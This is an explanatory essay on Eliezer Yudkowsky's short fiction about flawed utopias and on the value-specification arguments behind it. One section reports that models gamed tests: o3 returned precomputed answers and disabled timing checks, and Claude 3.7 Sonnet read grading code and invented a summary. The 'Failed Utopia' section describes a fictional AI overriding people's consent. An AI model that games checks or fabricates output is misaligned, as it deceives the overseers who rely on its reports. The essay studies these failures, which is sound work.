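# Eliezer Yudkowsky's short fiction on flawed utopias and optimization, 2008 to 2009

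## The arguments about wishes and good futures behind the stories

In 2008 and 2009 Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American artificial intelligence (AI) researcher, published short stories on two blogs, Overcoming Bias and LessWrong. They appeared among his essays on reasoning, ethics and the future of AI, and most illustrate an argument from those essays. In one, an AI remakes the world to make people happy. In another, a hero carries a sword that instantly kills anyone who wields it without good intentions. A third is about a people who care only about heaps of pebbles and are about to build minds smarter than their own.

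Yudkowsky had co-founded the Singularity Institute, a non-profit that later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), and worked there on what he called Friendly AI. *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* had used "Friendly" to mean benevolent, and by the time of the stories "Friendly AI" meant a superintelligent AI whose goals are good for humanity. He thought much of the difficulty lay in value specification, which means stating what people want so that a powerful optimizer pursuing the statement brings it about. An optimizer is any process that searches for and brings about outcomes that rank high on some measure. A chess program is a modest example, and it needs no feelings or understanding of what its makers intended.

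The stories work as intuition pumps, the philosopher Daniel Dennett's term for thought experiments that aim to draw out an intuitive judgement. To assess whether that judgement deserves any trust, readers need to turn to the essays.

Overcoming Bias began in November 2006, and LessWrong's *History of Less Wrong* names Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson as its principal contributors. Bloom (2019), in *A brief history of LessWrong*, relates that the topics drifted beyond the blog's original theme and that Yudkowsky moved to a new community site in 2009. The notice for the test version, which *Timeline of the rationality community* reproduces, told readers that nobody had yet imported the old posts. Members could post from 5 March. The older material followed with its original dates, which is why LessWrong now displays stories older than itself. The principal ones came out as follows:

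- *Sorting Pebbles Into Correct Heaps*, 10 August 2008, on Overcoming Bias
- *Failed Utopia #4-2*, 21 January 2009, on Overcoming Bias
- *Three Worlds Collide*, a novella in instalments about first contact with two alien species, 30 January to 6 February 2009, on Overcoming Bias
- *The Sword of Good*, 3 September 2009, on LessWrong
- *The Finale of the Ultimate Meta Mega Crossover*, 20 September 2009, on LessWrong; Yudkowsky recalls on his fiction page that he intended it as "utterly deranged fun"

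### The mother in the burning building

Yudkowsky's argument about wishes predates all of these stories. *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* (2007) describes a person in a wheelchair outside a burning building, with an elderly mother inside and no one within earshot. The person owns an Outcome Pump, an imaginary device with no mind. It contains a tiny time machine that resets time unless a specified outcome occurs. If the owner specifies heads and flips a coin, the only history anyone experiences is one in which the coin lands heads.

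The owner can also use a "future function" to give each outcome its own probability of a reset. If that probability is 99% for heads and 1% for tails, a fair coin comes up tails at odds of 99 to 1. An outcome that would ordinarily happen with probability p and triggers a reset with probability r has a new weight of p × (1 − r).

The Pump does not take instructions in English, so the user holds up a photograph for the scanners to match to the mother's body and makes the reset probability fall as her distance from the centre of the building grows. When the user presses Enter, the gas main explodes and throws her broken body high into the air, rapidly away from the centre of the building. This outcome scores very well on the specified measure. The device also has an Emergency Regret Button and assigns a reset probability of nearly 1 to any future in which the user presses it, but a burning beam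 kills the user first. The safeguard penalized only futures in which the button was pressed, so it did not rule out one in which the user died before pressing it.

If the owner adds a condition against scattering the building's materials over too large a volume, the mother falls from a second-storey window and breaks her neck. Yudkowsky then drafts a longer wish in the style of the Open-Source Wish Project, whose contributors tried to write wishes without loopholes. It rules out getting the mother outside by crumbling the walls until the building has no boundary, or by waiting for a rescue worker to remove her body after the fire. Each clause is there because the drafter foresaw one way the wish could be granted and disliked the outcome. The clause records that judgement but not the values behind it, so it gives no guidance about outcomes the drafter didn't foresee. A wish extended in this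 way becomes a lookup table, like a calculator whose programmer types in the answer to every sum separately.

Only the owner's values themselves would close the gap, and there are many of them. The owner wants the mother alive, but also unburned, free of trauma and still among the people she knows. A wormhole that sent her to a desert island would be better than death but much worse than rescue by a fireman. Losing the family dog in the rescue would be acceptable, though worse than saving it too. A stranger's death would not be acceptable, and it is less clear whether a convicted murderer's would be. Yudkowsky grants that all these judgements have a finite Kolmogorov complexity, meaning that some shortest program would reproduce them, but adds that this program need not be small. He concludes, "There is no safe wish smaller than an entire human morality," though a genie that had that whole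 morality would hardly need the wish.

Yudkowsky argues that people miss the danger because they never consider plans they would find abhorrent. A human rescuer, for example, doesn't consider blowing up the house. He compares this mistake to that of biologists who once expected selection for small populations to produce animals that restrained their own breeding. When experimenters imposed such selection in the laboratory, the result was cannibalism, mainly of young females.

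Some readers have objected that the device, as Yudkowsky defines it, would often behave better than this. The Pump starts from ordinary probabilities, and rescues from burning buildings are far more common than explosions that throw people clear of them. If, to use invented numbers, a rescue has one chance in ten and the explosion one in a million, the explosion is the likelier result only if its chance of escaping a reset is more than 100,000 times the rescue's. In Yudkowsky's own example of a graded function, for a machine that pays out money, a tenfold larger payout is only ten times likelier to escape a reset. With a function that gradual, a rescue would be much likelier than the explosion. The objectors point to quantilizers, proposed systems that choose at random among the better ordinary options instead of searching for the best one. The objection is sound but limited, and it narrows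 the lesson. Incomplete wishes are most dangerous when given to something that searches hard for extremes. A gentler device would mostly produce the usual ways of leaving a burning building, though some of those are also fatal.

Readers have also disputed what the essay is about. In May 2024 Yudkowsky added a note complaining that people were citing it as proof that he had expected superintelligent machines to have trouble understanding human values. He pointed out that the example contains no AI. It is about how much information human values contain, and therefore how much a designer must get an AI to want, regardless of what the AI already knows. The original text supports this. But the other reading had respectable sources. *Value is Complex and Fragile*, a 2012 retelling, asked readers to picture an advanced AI as an Outcome Pump and explained that a mind unlike ours "wouldn't know what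 not to do." That is a claim about what the AI knows, which Yudkowsky's argument did not depend on.

### The Pebblesorters

*Sorting Pebbles Into Correct Heaps* is about the gap between knowing what someone values and valuing it oneself. Yudkowsky invents a species whose one passion is to build correct heaps of pebbles and scatter incorrect ones. They cannot explain what makes a heap correct, though heaps of 23 and 29 have always seemed right to them. A great leader once declared 91 correct, and his followers built many heaps of that size, until later generations came to feel that 91 was wrong and scattered them. Two countries fought a nuclear war over whether a heap of 1957 was correct, which ended when a philosopher set a heap of 103 beside a heap of 19.

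The reader gradually sees that the correct heaps are the prime numbers, which no Pebblesorter realizes. Heaps of 91 and 1957 are incorrect because 91 is 7 times 13 and 1957 is 19 times 103. The Pebblesorters are now close to building self-improving AI. A minority, the Heap Relativists, warn that such a machine might settle on heaps of 8. Everyone else finds this absurd, since smarter creatures have always built better heaps. They assume that even an AI with the goal of making heaps of 91 would grow wise enough to see the mistake and rewrite its goal. So they keep throwing algorithms together until some kind of intelligence emerges.

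An outsider can easily see the error. An AI with that goal would know that 91 is 7 times 13, but knowing this would give it no reason to stop, because greater intelligence makes an AI better at pursuing its goal, whatever that goal is.

One reader replied that a superintelligence would spot the primes at once, so the Pebblesorters need only tell it to make "correct" heaps. But they would have to give the machine that instruction with its intended meaning, which they don't know themselves. LessWrong members reposted the fable in 2012 under the label *SEQ RERUN*, with a summary that focuses on this problem of a society that does not understand its own values. A commenter called ShardPhoenix thought the analogy was strained because human morality is surely far more complicated than primality. Another answered that readers would have missed a more complicated pattern.

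That is a fair defence of the storytelling, but the simple rule also matters to the philosophical argument, because it guarantees that there is a fact about which heaps are correct. The Pebblesorters can therefore be mistaken by their own standard and can make real progress. Yudkowsky believes something similar of human morality, and this suits his case against both the relativists and the optimists in the fable. However, the fable assumes that such facts exist, so it gives no reason to change their mind to a reader who doubts that human moral disagreements have settled answers.

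### What a good future would be like

If an AI must contain a whole morality, it helps to know what that morality would recommend once the urgent problems are solved. Yudkowsky took up this question in December 2008 and January 2009 in his Fun Theory essays about what would make a very long, very capable life worth living. LessWrong's *Fun Theory* describes one worry he argued against, that people with greatly improved minds, or with machines to meet every need, would run out of challenges and grow bored.

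*Serious Stories* opens with Yudkowsky's complaint that nobody would want to live in any of the utopias of philosophy, fiction or religion. George Orwell had said much the same in 1943. He thought people could describe happiness only as relief from something, so Dickens can make a poor family happy over a roast goose, while the residents of perfect worlds seem joyless and faintly repulsive. Writers also face this problem in their craft, since manuals tell them that stories need conflict and pain.

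As a young man, Yudkowsky pictured AI as a genie granting each person's wishes, and concluded that no stories could happen in such a world. He later thought this should have made him doubt whether that world was a good one. He still judges stories and lives by different criteria, since being shot at by assassins can improve a story but few people feel their lives are worse without it. Tragedy may dominate great fiction simply because pain is easier to produce than pleasure and easier to convey in writing.

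Yudkowsky also asks how much pain a good future should keep. The philosopher David Pearce proposes to abolish suffering by re-engineering nervous systems, which Yudkowsky thinks is probably feasible. He prefers what he calls the path of courage, which would make people stronger and remove the pain that destroys them, but leave broken hearts in place. He gives his reasons, then wonders whether he merely favours the smaller change. He ends the essay by admitting that he does not know.

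In *Eutopia is Scary*, published four days later, he argues that a eutopia, a future that really is good to live in, would unsettle us. If Benjamin Franklin were dropped into the early twenty-first century, he might well agree that life had improved, but parts of it would still disgust and frighten him. Yudkowsky means that they would do so *because* they are improvements, not because of a hidden flaw. He tried the exercise on himself by inventing a better world in which he, an admirer of open science, would feel out of place. It had no textbooks, and its people thought that talking about science in public was as rude as giving away the end of a film. To his surprise, he began to find this world attractive.

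Yudkowsky warns that most changes make things worse, so the fact that a change is shocking is no evidence that it is right. Even so, his example of Franklin being shocked by the present assumes that the changes since Franklin's time were improvements. One commenter on the essays asked how anyone knows that, since Franklin might be horrified because some things in the present are horrifying. Another answered that he would be horrified either by real evils, such as nuclear weapons, or by the lifting of old taboos, which is what we mean by moral progress. The reply was that the people who held those taboos probably counted them among their deepest values. Nobody in the exchange had a way for a shocked person to tell which kind of shock they were feeling, and readers of a story about a disturbing future are in the same position as Franklin.

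*31 Laws of Fun* (26 January 2009) condenses the essays into advice for anyone imagining a better world. Yudkowsky suggests picturing an ordinary day after the novelty has worn off, since streets of gold sound wonderful to a tired peasant and may pall within two months. Several of the conditions bear directly on the stories:

- **Challenge.** Making a video game easier can spoil it, and the same goes for a life. A good future clears away drudgery to make room for harder and better problems.
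- **Novelty.** People need experiences that teach them something new, at a pace that matches how fast they learn. Greater intelligence uses up old pleasures sooner but opens problems that were previously out of reach.
- **Living by one's own strength.** Hunter-gatherers strung their own bows and played their own music. Yudkowsky distrusts futures full of buttons that do more and more for people who understand less and less, and he wants the inhabitants to become more formidable over time.
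- **Control of one's own life.** People should plan their own futures without superior beings arranging events for them. He would put the effort into a good initial choice of stable rules, the same for everyone.
- **Ties to other people.** Other minds are among the most complicated things anyone deals with, so a world in which people need each other less is a simpler and poorer one. He specifically advises against supplying artificially perfect romantic partners.

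The advice about partners comes from "Interpersonal Entanglement", an essay published on 20 January 2009. *Failed Utopia #4-2* appeared the next day, and LessWrong Wiki's *The Fun Theory Sequence* lists the story directly after the essay.

### Losing one value

In *Value is Fragile* (29 January 2009), Yudkowsky argues that a future with most of the items on a list like this need not be mostly good. His thesis is that a future will contain almost nothing of worth unless it is shaped by goals inherited reliably and in detail from human morals. Human morals here include metamorals, the standards people use to criticize and revise their morals.

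Yudkowsky supports the claim by imagining minds that each lack one component of human value. The first has nearly all of human value except boredom, so it finds the best experience available and replays it until the end of time. The second has the right feelings but does not care whether they correspond to anything, so it feels that it has made a discovery or helped a friend without doing either. The third cares about everything except conscious experience, and it goes on making genuine discoveries with no one there to enjoy them. Yudkowsky is not sure that this last mind is possible. He also says that not every such loss would be total, but that more than one would be.

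Yudkowsky argues that a superintelligence would not necessarily find endless repetition pointless, because "pointless" is a human judgment. Any optimizer has reason to explore until it finds a good option, but most would then repeat that option indefinitely. The human desire for a steady supply of new things is a quirk of our evolution. He gives a similar answer to people who would happily leave the future to strange minds with strange values of their own. The minds they imagine are conscious, curious and varied, so they already share some human values. He thinks a universe full of paperclips is more likely.

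Hanson had read the whole series and still disagreed. He asked whether Yudkowsky thought the universe had been very lucky to produce human values. Yudkowsky answered that of course it looks lucky to creatures who judge it by those same values. Other readers questioned the assumption that a single optimizer would be in charge. They argued that when many agents compete, none can push one measure to its limit, so more of what people value might survive. One reader worried that a future could preserve human morals in aggregate and still horrify many individuals, because humans differ.

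The three examples show that value has parts that cannot replace one another, but they are much weaker evidence about how likely a bad outcome is. Each example removes one part completely and then gives the rest to an optimizer with unlimited power, and neither step follows from the complexity of human values. Yudkowsky knew that the essay stated its conclusion without proving it, and he refers readers to three-quarters of everything he had written on Overcoming Bias for the argument.

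### A rival account of why utopias repel

Holden Karnofsky, who writes the blog Cold Takes, later surveyed several hundred people about how appealing they found various utopias. *Why Describing Utopia Goes Badly* reports that he tested the most appealing ones he could find, along with some of his own, and none averaged as high as 4 on a 5-point scale. He argues that describing a utopia makes it sound dull, because it lacks conflict, and alien, because it is many steps from the life readers know. It also sounds homogeneous, because a writer can depict only a few ways of living and readers imagine everyone forced into them. He suspects that this makes a book like *Brave New World* easy to write, since almost any future seems menacing when described in enough detail. The best-scoring entry in his survey avoided detail and promised freedom to live as one likes, which made it hard to picture.

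Karnofsky and Yudkowsky agree about the dullness of utopias, and both observe that people of the past would recoil from the present. They disagree about why readers recoil from utopias. Karnofsky thinks the reaction mostly reflects the limits of description and is little evidence of whether the world would be good. Yudkowsky thinks readers are often responding to a real defect, such as a life with nothing left to strive for, and Fun Theory is his attempt to list the defects. Karnofsky treats strangeness as an obstacle, while Yudkowsky partly recommends it. *Utopia links*, Karnofsky's follow-up, quotes a third explanation from Overcoming Bias, which is that people praise peace, justice and prosperity when describing ideal worlds, but their allegiance to such worlds is "paper thin".

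Karnofsky's point about homogeneity applies most directly to Yudkowsky's fiction. A short story can follow only one or two people, and readers will take their lives as a sample of the whole world. *Failed Utopia #4-2* follows one man on his first day in a future that an AI has arranged for him.

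## "Failed Utopia #4-2": an AI that maximizes happiness under 107 rules

Stephen Grass wakes up feeling that he is falling. When he puts out his hands to steady himself, the push throws him into the air, and he comes down too slowly. He is thinner, his old scars have faded, and the fingertip he lost in a knife accident is back. A weeping woman is in the windowless stone cell with him. She is more beautiful than anyone he has ever met, including his wife, and she insists that none of this is her doing. When he says he is happily married, she tells him that he isn't anymore.

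A withered old figure appears and explains the situation through a fable. A fool who was almost wise found a lamp with an infant genie inside and raised it himself. He gave it a single wish, for people to be happy, because he thought this contained every other wish. The young genie asked about drugs, pleasant lies and lives arranged from outside, and he made it unwilling to use them. He had given it 107 precautions when it grew up, sooner than he expected, over about three hours. The woman explains that the figure is a self-improving AI that somebody programmed wrongly.

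The AI has reversed Stephen's ageing, made his body able to repair itself and thrive on cake, and filled the air with guards that prevent killing. But it has also concluded that men and women cannot make each other as happy as they could be, even in true love, because each is too different from what the other wants. So it has moved all the men to Mars and all the women to a distant place that readers take to be Venus. It has created sentient partners for the men, called verthandi, like the woman in the cell, and the women have counterparts of their own. Stephen's wife Helen and daughter Lisa are well, but he will not be able to reach them for decades. The AI expects humanity to be considerably happier starting in about a week.

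Stephen asks the AI to die. It replies that roughly 89.8% of humanity has now made the same request, and that one of the precautions will end it when that figure reaches 90%. A moment later it is gone, but everything it did remains. Stephen walks out under two small moons, finds Earth in the sky and vomits on the new grass of Mars.

### What the precautions did

The precautions that the story mentions all seem to work. The AI never lies, and it won't even call itself an "Artificial Intelligence", because Stephen's ideas about that term would mislead him. It doesn't edit anyone's mind. It leaves the men to rebuild science and technology for themselves, and it shuts down at the threshold.

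The rule against touching minds even helps to cause the disaster. The AI says it could reconcile what men and women want only by breaking that rule, so it separates them instead. Each rule removes some plans and leaves the ranking of the others unchanged, so the AI picks the best plan that no rule forbids. No rule protects existing marriages or requires consent. The programmer deliberately left out consent because he knew people can be wrong about what will make them happy. The AI admits that Stephen is not really mistaken, but none of its rules covers his objection.

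The shutdown rule has the same fault as the regret button in "The Hidden Complexity of Wishes", because it depends on a complaint that may come too late. Readers also pointed out that an AI that can predict every argument Stephen will make should have predicted the vote, and that a happiness maximizer would normally have reason to keep running. One answer in the comments was that shutdown is a bare rule with no weight in the AI's calculations. That explains why the AI doesn't resist at the end, but not why it chose a plan that would make it lose control so soon. Yudkowsky wrote the story in one night, and the rule may just be a way of removing the AI from the story.

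The AI also tells Stephen that it knows exactly how people would have wanted it programmed if they had foreseen the consequences, but adds, "I was not programmed to care." This knowledge helps it predict how the men will react but, as with the Pebblesorters' AI that has the goal of making heaps of 91, gives it no reason to stop. The knowledge would change its choice only if its goal referred to those wishes, as in coherent extrapolated volition, Yudkowsky's 2004 proposal that an AI should pursue what people would want if they knew more and thought better.

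### The price of a slight gain

An example with invented numbers shows how little the AI needs to gain. Suppose it has three plans that all cure ageing and disease, each with a happiness score that already subtracts any grief along the way.

| Plan | Happiness | Existing ties kept | Allowed by the rules? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave families together | 90 | 95 | Yes |
| Alter minds so that couples suit each other | 97 | 90 | No |
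| Separate the sexes and create new partners | 92 | 5 | Yes |

The AI would prefer to alter minds, but a rule forbids it, so it separates families instead. This gains 2 points of happiness and loses 90 points of something the AI does not count. If it gave existing relationships even one-fortieth of the weight it gives happiness, it would leave families together. Some readers proposed adding a 108th precaution, which another reader compared to asking for a ship with 7,001 hulls after hearing that an iceberg has pierced all 7,000 hulls of another.

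Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell proved a general version in *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2021). They describe the world by L numerical attributes, one for each thing a person cares about. The person's utility, U, rises with every attribute. A constraint, C(s) ≤ 0, limits which states s are possible, and C also rises with every attribute, so the world cannot contain unlimited amounts of everything. Each attribute i has a minimum value, bᵢ. A robot receives a proxy for U that depends on only J of the attributes, where J < L. It then changes the world continuously, passing only through possible states, to maximize the proxy.

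Their first theorem is that if the world settles into a final state, every attribute missing from the proxy will be at its minimum. If one were still above its minimum, the robot could lower it a little to make room to raise an attribute that the proxy includes. This would increase the proxy, so the state could not have been final.

This outcome may still be tolerable, depending on where the floors are. The second theorem gives the conditions under which it can be arbitrarily bad. For any level of utility u, the possible states worth at least u must form a compact set, which roughly means that changing the world enough in any direction makes it either impossible or worse than u. At least one missing attribute must also have a low enough floor. Full optimization then eventually lowers utility to u or below, whichever incomplete proxy the person chose.

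The paper illustrates this with a system that recommends online content. Utility is the sum of advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and community well-being. None of the four can fall below zero, and their squares can add up to at most 100. The proxy includes only revenue and engagement. If these two start at 2 each and the other two at about 6.8 each, total utility starts at about 17.6. As the system shifts resources towards the proxy, utility rises to 20, when all four stand at 5, and then falls to about 14.1, when revenue and engagement reach 7.1 and the others reach zero. Anyone who saw only the rise would conclude that the proxy was good.

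In these terms, the 107 precautions set high minimums for things like honesty and bodily safety but none for marriage, so the AI breaks up marriages. The second theorem's extreme result does not follow for Stephen's world because the rules keep so much else in place, which may be why parts of that world are so attractive.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also examine two remedies. A robot that held every missing attribute constant would do no harm, but it would have to protect a long list of things that nobody had told it about. Alternatively, people could revise the proxy at regular intervals if the robot changed the world slowly enough for them to react, but nobody in the story has that chance. In their model, as on Mars in the story, switching the machine off prevents further changes but does not undo those already made.

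### Why the AI made the verthandi

In *Interpersonal Entanglement* (2009), Yudkowsky had explained what troubled him about artificial partners. The essay starts from a remark in a chat channel that living in a volcano lair with "catgirls", the word he uses for romantic partners who are not conscious, would greatly improve life for most of humanity. He accepts the lair as a minimum that any grander vision of the future ought to beat, but he objects to the partners because love, perhaps the most complicated pleasure people have, would become a single-player game with a mindless partner.

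Yudkowsky still thinks there is a problem to solve. He argues from evolutionary psychology that men and women have conflicting reproductive interests, so most of them are not what the other sex would most prefer. He imagines the two sexes drifting to opposite sides of the galaxy with their artificial lovers, and finds it sad. He would rather give both sexes a few psychological nudges, which he bets could remove 90% of the needless frustration for large numbers of people.

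The verthandi are conscious, so the complaint about mindless partners no longer applies, and the horror has to come from the separation alone. The rule against touching minds, a precaution most people would think wise, also forbids the nudges that Yudkowsky himself favoured as a remedy.

Creating conscious partners raises a difficulty that the essay mentions only in passing. The woman in the cell is five minutes old, and the AI made her to suit a man who looks at her in horror. None of the 107 rules stopped the AI from creating people for a purpose. In the comments, Yudkowsky asked readers to have some sympathy for her, and said that the verthandi have different personalities and that men sometimes reject them.

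### Readers who would move to Mars

Many readers were not horrified by a world without ageing or hunger in which people would soon love their new partners, and several said they would prefer it to the present one. This surprised Yudkowsky, who suspected that the same readers would have attacked the story if he had called it "Successful Utopia #4-2". But he also said that he would probably press a button to swap our world for this one, because people are dying now and the survivors would have more time to work on a better AI. He and his critics therefore disagreed less than it seemed. The future in the story is a failure compared with what such a powerful AI could have achieved, and one reader suggested the word "mehtopia" for such cases.

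Commenters differed more over whether the grief matters if it passes. One said that men and women could reunite in a few decades if they chose. Z. M. Davis replied that this was the most horrifying part, because they would not choose to. Davis argued that by the time they had rebuilt spacecraft, they would be too happy to want to go back, since hardly anyone can sulk for twenty years in surroundings that a superintelligence has designed to change their values. A later reply, written as if by an older Davis to the younger one, called the change a large Kaldor–Hicks improvement, meaning that the winners gain enough that they could compensate the losers. It attributed the earlier horror to politics, since both Davises wanted a world with less rigid gender roles.

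Davis's first comment exposes a loophole in the rule about minds. The AI leaves Stephen's brain alone but chooses surroundings that will predictably change what he loves. If the programmer wanted to protect what people care about, his rule protected the wrong thing. The later reply is right that the gains are enormous, but it does not settle whether to weigh them by the men's preferences on the first day or a year later.

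Another reader, Jiro, tried to find out which part of the story produces the reaction. In one of Jiro's variations, the AI creates no new people and moves existing people into better matches, far from their old partners. In another, it breaks up every couple and then wireheads everyone (stimulates pleasure directly in their brains). The first variation has no artificial partners, so someone who dislikes it is probably objecting to the coercion.

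### Friends, daughters and everyone else

During a LessWrong group reread in 2013, one reader wrote that the story seemed to assume there are exactly two genders, everyone is heterosexual, and the sexes need each other only for romance. The reader added that even a five-year-old would ask about friends who are girls. A defender replied that the AI's failure is the point of the story and that the AI does not speak for the author. The plot also covers perhaps ten minutes of one man's shock, which leaves little room for his colleagues.

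The defence works for some of the omissions. Separating people from their friends and parents is a further harm, and an AI that overlooks it has failed more badly. But the defence does not explain why Stephen never mentions his daughter after the AI tells him he has lost her too, or why the AI claims that the sexes are too different to make each other most happy. The story presents the AI as unable to lie, so readers have reason to accept that claim within the fiction, and Yudkowsky himself had argued for something similar in *Interpersonal Entanglement*. The story gives no clue about what happened to gay, bisexual and nonbinary people, though a commenter in the original thread guessed that they might be "on a moon somewhere".

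### Knowing what people want and caring about it

Another argument in the comments began when a reader proposed wishing for a future in which he would not regret the wish. Others joked that the genie could remove his capacity for regret, or squash him. Will_Newsome objected that a genie able to interpret the words of a request would also interpret its obvious implications, since speakers of a language do not separate the two. He argued that a genie that stopped at the words would be acting like a hostile lawyer, and that its hostility would need explaining. Another commenter, wedrifid, replied that the genie need not be hostile, because it might care about the request but not about the person making it. They agreed that a genie that understood the implications would be only somewhat harder to build, and that either kind would be dangerous, though Will_Newsome thought the literal one far worse.

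Will_Newsome's objection is a good one against genies that misread English, but it does not apply to Stephen's AI. The programmer built the AI's goal in directly, and the AI understands both happiness and Stephen's complaint.

Language models have since made it much easier to build AI that understands human values. In *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, Matthew Barnett (2023) argued that GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time, was evidence against part of what MIRI had said about value specification. He said anyone could ask GPT-4 whether an outcome was good and get an answer nearly as sensible as an ordinary person's. In principle, a developer could use such answers as the goal of another system, and MIRI had described finding such a goal as a hard problem in its own right. Barnett did not claim that MIRI had expected AIs to misunderstand people, or that GPT-4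 cared about human values.

According to Barnett, MIRI's researchers replied that the difficulty had always been getting an AI to care, and that getting it to pursue any chosen goal was nearly all of the problem. Yudkowsky draws the same distinction in his 2024 note on the burning-building essay. In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and his MIRI colleague Nate Soares argue that developers who train an AI cannot choose what it ends up wanting.

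"Failed Utopia #4-2" supports Barnett's account of the history. The almost-wise fool's AI pursues exactly the goal he gave it, and his mistake is in the goal. If someone described the plan to divide humanity to a present-day language model and asked whether people would want it, the model would very probably answer no. The story leaves out the problem of getting a chosen goal into a machine at all. Yudkowsky said in the comments that he did not consider its scenario likely, because most programmers that careless would simply kill everyone.

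Current systems sometimes do things they can recognize as unwanted. *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) describes tests by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, in which models cheated to get high scores. In one task, OpenAI's o3 had to write a fast program. It instead found and returned the correct answer that the scoring system had already computed, and disabled the step that would have let the system measure the program's running time. The testers asked o3 ten times whether this plan fitted the user's intention, and it answered no each time. On some other tasks it reliably thought its cheating was acceptable. Telling it not to cheat made almost no difference on the task where METR tried this. A model may recognize a problem only when asked about it, but o3's written reasoning also showed it planning such tricks.

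The problem had not gone away by 2026. For *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026), Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner built eight settings in which a model could score well by doing something its users did not intend. In one, a model had to summarize several articles, but one file was empty. Claude 3.7 Sonnet read the scoring code, saw that it checked only the format, and made up a summary. All the leading models they tested exploited the task in most of the settings. In four pairs of models, reinforcement learning for reasoning raised the rate of exploitation by 32% to 170%. Explicit instructions not to exploit the task reduced the behaviour considerably more than METR had found, but did not end it. Most of these models date from 2025, so newer ones may behave differently.

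These results show that a model can understand a request and still not carry it out as intended. They are much weaker evidence for an AI like the one in the story, which pursues one stable goal across the solar system. A model that cheats on a programming test may have no such goal.

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) extends the theory to machines that do. It considers an agent that knows its environment and perfectly maximizes a fixed measure of outcomes. Under the paper's conditions, a measure safe for such an agent would have to contain an impractically large amount of information about what its designers want, whether they wrote it by hand or trained it on human judgements. An agent that acted at random would be too incompetent to do great harm, but it would also achieve little. Limiting the agent's abilities by the right amount avoids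 catastrophe and still produces something of value. If those conditions hold, Barnett's proposal has a serious weakness, because answers as good as an ordinary person's may not be good enough for a machine that searches for extremes.

### Later utopias

Yudkowsky wondered in the comments what would happen if he wrote the successful version. Other writers have tried to write one. A recent LessWrong list of utopian and near-utopian worlds includes "Failed Utopia #4-2" alongside Iain M. Banks's Culture novels, the My Little Pony story *Friendship Is Optimal* and Stuart Armstrong's "Just Another Day in Utopia".

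In Armstrong's story, machines arrange adventures for a woman called Ishtar, with as much danger and pain as she has chosen. She meets a gardener who has spent two centuries shaping a landscape and has refused all protection for it. One reader objected that Ishtar's adventure might destroy one of the last Stradivarius violins, which would be a loss for everyone.

The same list introduces an adaptation of the epilogue to Alexander Wales's serial *Worth the Candle*, in which an all-powerful intelligence sends a representative to each person when the old world ends. One asks a farmer's permission before curing his bad knee. Another tells a grieving mother that her son can return only after a three-hour consultation with the people his return would affect. But a university teacher notices that his students vanished from the classroom before anyone asked them. His visitor answers that the difference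 in power was unavoidable, and that it seemed better to be open about it.

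## "The Sword of Good": who may be trusted with ultimate power

"Failed Utopia #4-2" gives a machine complete power over humanity. In "The Sword of Good", which Yudkowsky published eight months later, one man is about to gain that power and another has to decide whether to let him.

Hirou, a keen reader of fantasy novels, arrives in a magical empire from our world and learns that he is its lost heir. He receives the Sword of Good, which kills the unworthy at a touch, including nine out of ten people who try to wield it. He sets out with the wizard Dolf and the pirate captain Selena to stop the Lord of Dark from casting the Spell of Infinite Doom. The spell would put the world's people, and nature itself, under a single will until the end of days. A prophecy describes parts of the quest in detail but breaks off when the heir must choose between Good and Bad. Hirou doesn't see why the choice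 would be difficult, since the options are already labelled Good and Bad.

The Lord of Dark receives them sitting in something like an office chair. A trap in his palace has just killed Alek, a thief in their party whom Selena loves. The Lord of Dark promises to revive Alek after casting the spell and asks for nothing in return. The spell requires the sacrifice of a great wizard, so he then asks Hirou to kill Dolf and hand over the Sword. Hirou can't believe that this is the great temptation. The Lord of Dark answers that the choice is "about deciding which is which" and asks what wrong he has done.

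Selena and Dolf say that the Lord of Dark drains the life from worms, commands the "Bad Races" and means to destroy the Equilibrium, the balance of nature. He reminds Selena that she eats mammals. He says that humans first attacked his country three thousand years ago, on a false charge that its people ate human flesh. He adds that wizards speak of Equilibrium only when they don't want to help someone. As he talks, Hirou reconsiders his journey and realizes what he has taken part in. The Sword then fills Hirou's mind with the pain of millions of people and, wanting only to make it stop, he kills Dolf.

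Before the spell takes effect, the Lord of Dark, Vhazhar, makes himself touch the blade and survives. Hirou warns him that the Sword tests only good intentions. Vhazhar promises to be careful and adds, "I won't trust myself." Hirou says he doesn't trust him either but doesn't expect there is anyone better, and closes his eyes "until the end of the world". Yudkowsky confirmed in the comments that the phrase meant the end of the world as it had been.

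### What Hirou saw on the way

Yudkowsky shows the evidence against the heroes from the start. The story opens with seven orcs guarding a doorway. When they see the intruders, their faces take on a look that a human "would interpret as hatred, or surprise", and Selena kills them all. The scene reads like the start of any fantasy battle, and the word "surprise" is easy to overlook. In the throne room, the Lord of Dark accuses Dolf of eight murders and names the victims, who are the seven guards and a magus whom Hirou stabbed upstairs. The story then repeats the description of the orcs' faces word for word, and Hirou wonders why he saw nothing wrong.

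A legless beggar appears in a single sentence, as Hirou rides through a provincial capital trying to behave like Aragorn in *The Lord of the Rings* and wonders whether the beggar is a spy. Dolf has already used a brush of his staff to heal a scratch on Selena's arm and to relieve Hirou's nausea. Readers therefore know that a healer is riding past the beggar, but nobody in the scene makes the connection. Hirou makes it only when the Lord of Dark accuses the wizards of healing their friends and leaving cripples to suffer in the streets.

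At an inn, Selena kills two sleeping guards and threatens a courier with skinning, castration and blinding. Dolf then shows him a vision so terrible that he gives up his message. The party leaves three corpses and a few gold coins to pay for the cleaning. Hirou senses that something is going wrong, but he can't think of anything to say that wouldn't interfere with the interrogation. Later, in the throne room, he recognizes that threats of death count as torture under the laws of his own world, and he admits that he kept quiet because speaking up would have been awkward. He also realizes that he never asked why his parentage should entitle him to rule millions of people.

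### What a name can hide

The story's first argument is that moral labels can stop people from examining what they do. Yudkowsky traced the idea to a conversation with Hanson and the philosopher Nick Bostrom about what he calls "suspension of moral disbelief". His main example is his family's Passover Seder, the Jewish ritual meal, where they would recite the ten plagues and spill drops of wine in sorrow for the Egyptians, yet nobody said that God had been wrong to kill their first-born sons. He thinks a social setting can conceal any evil if mentioning it would seem out of place. Authors can conceal evil even more easily because they create the whole setting.

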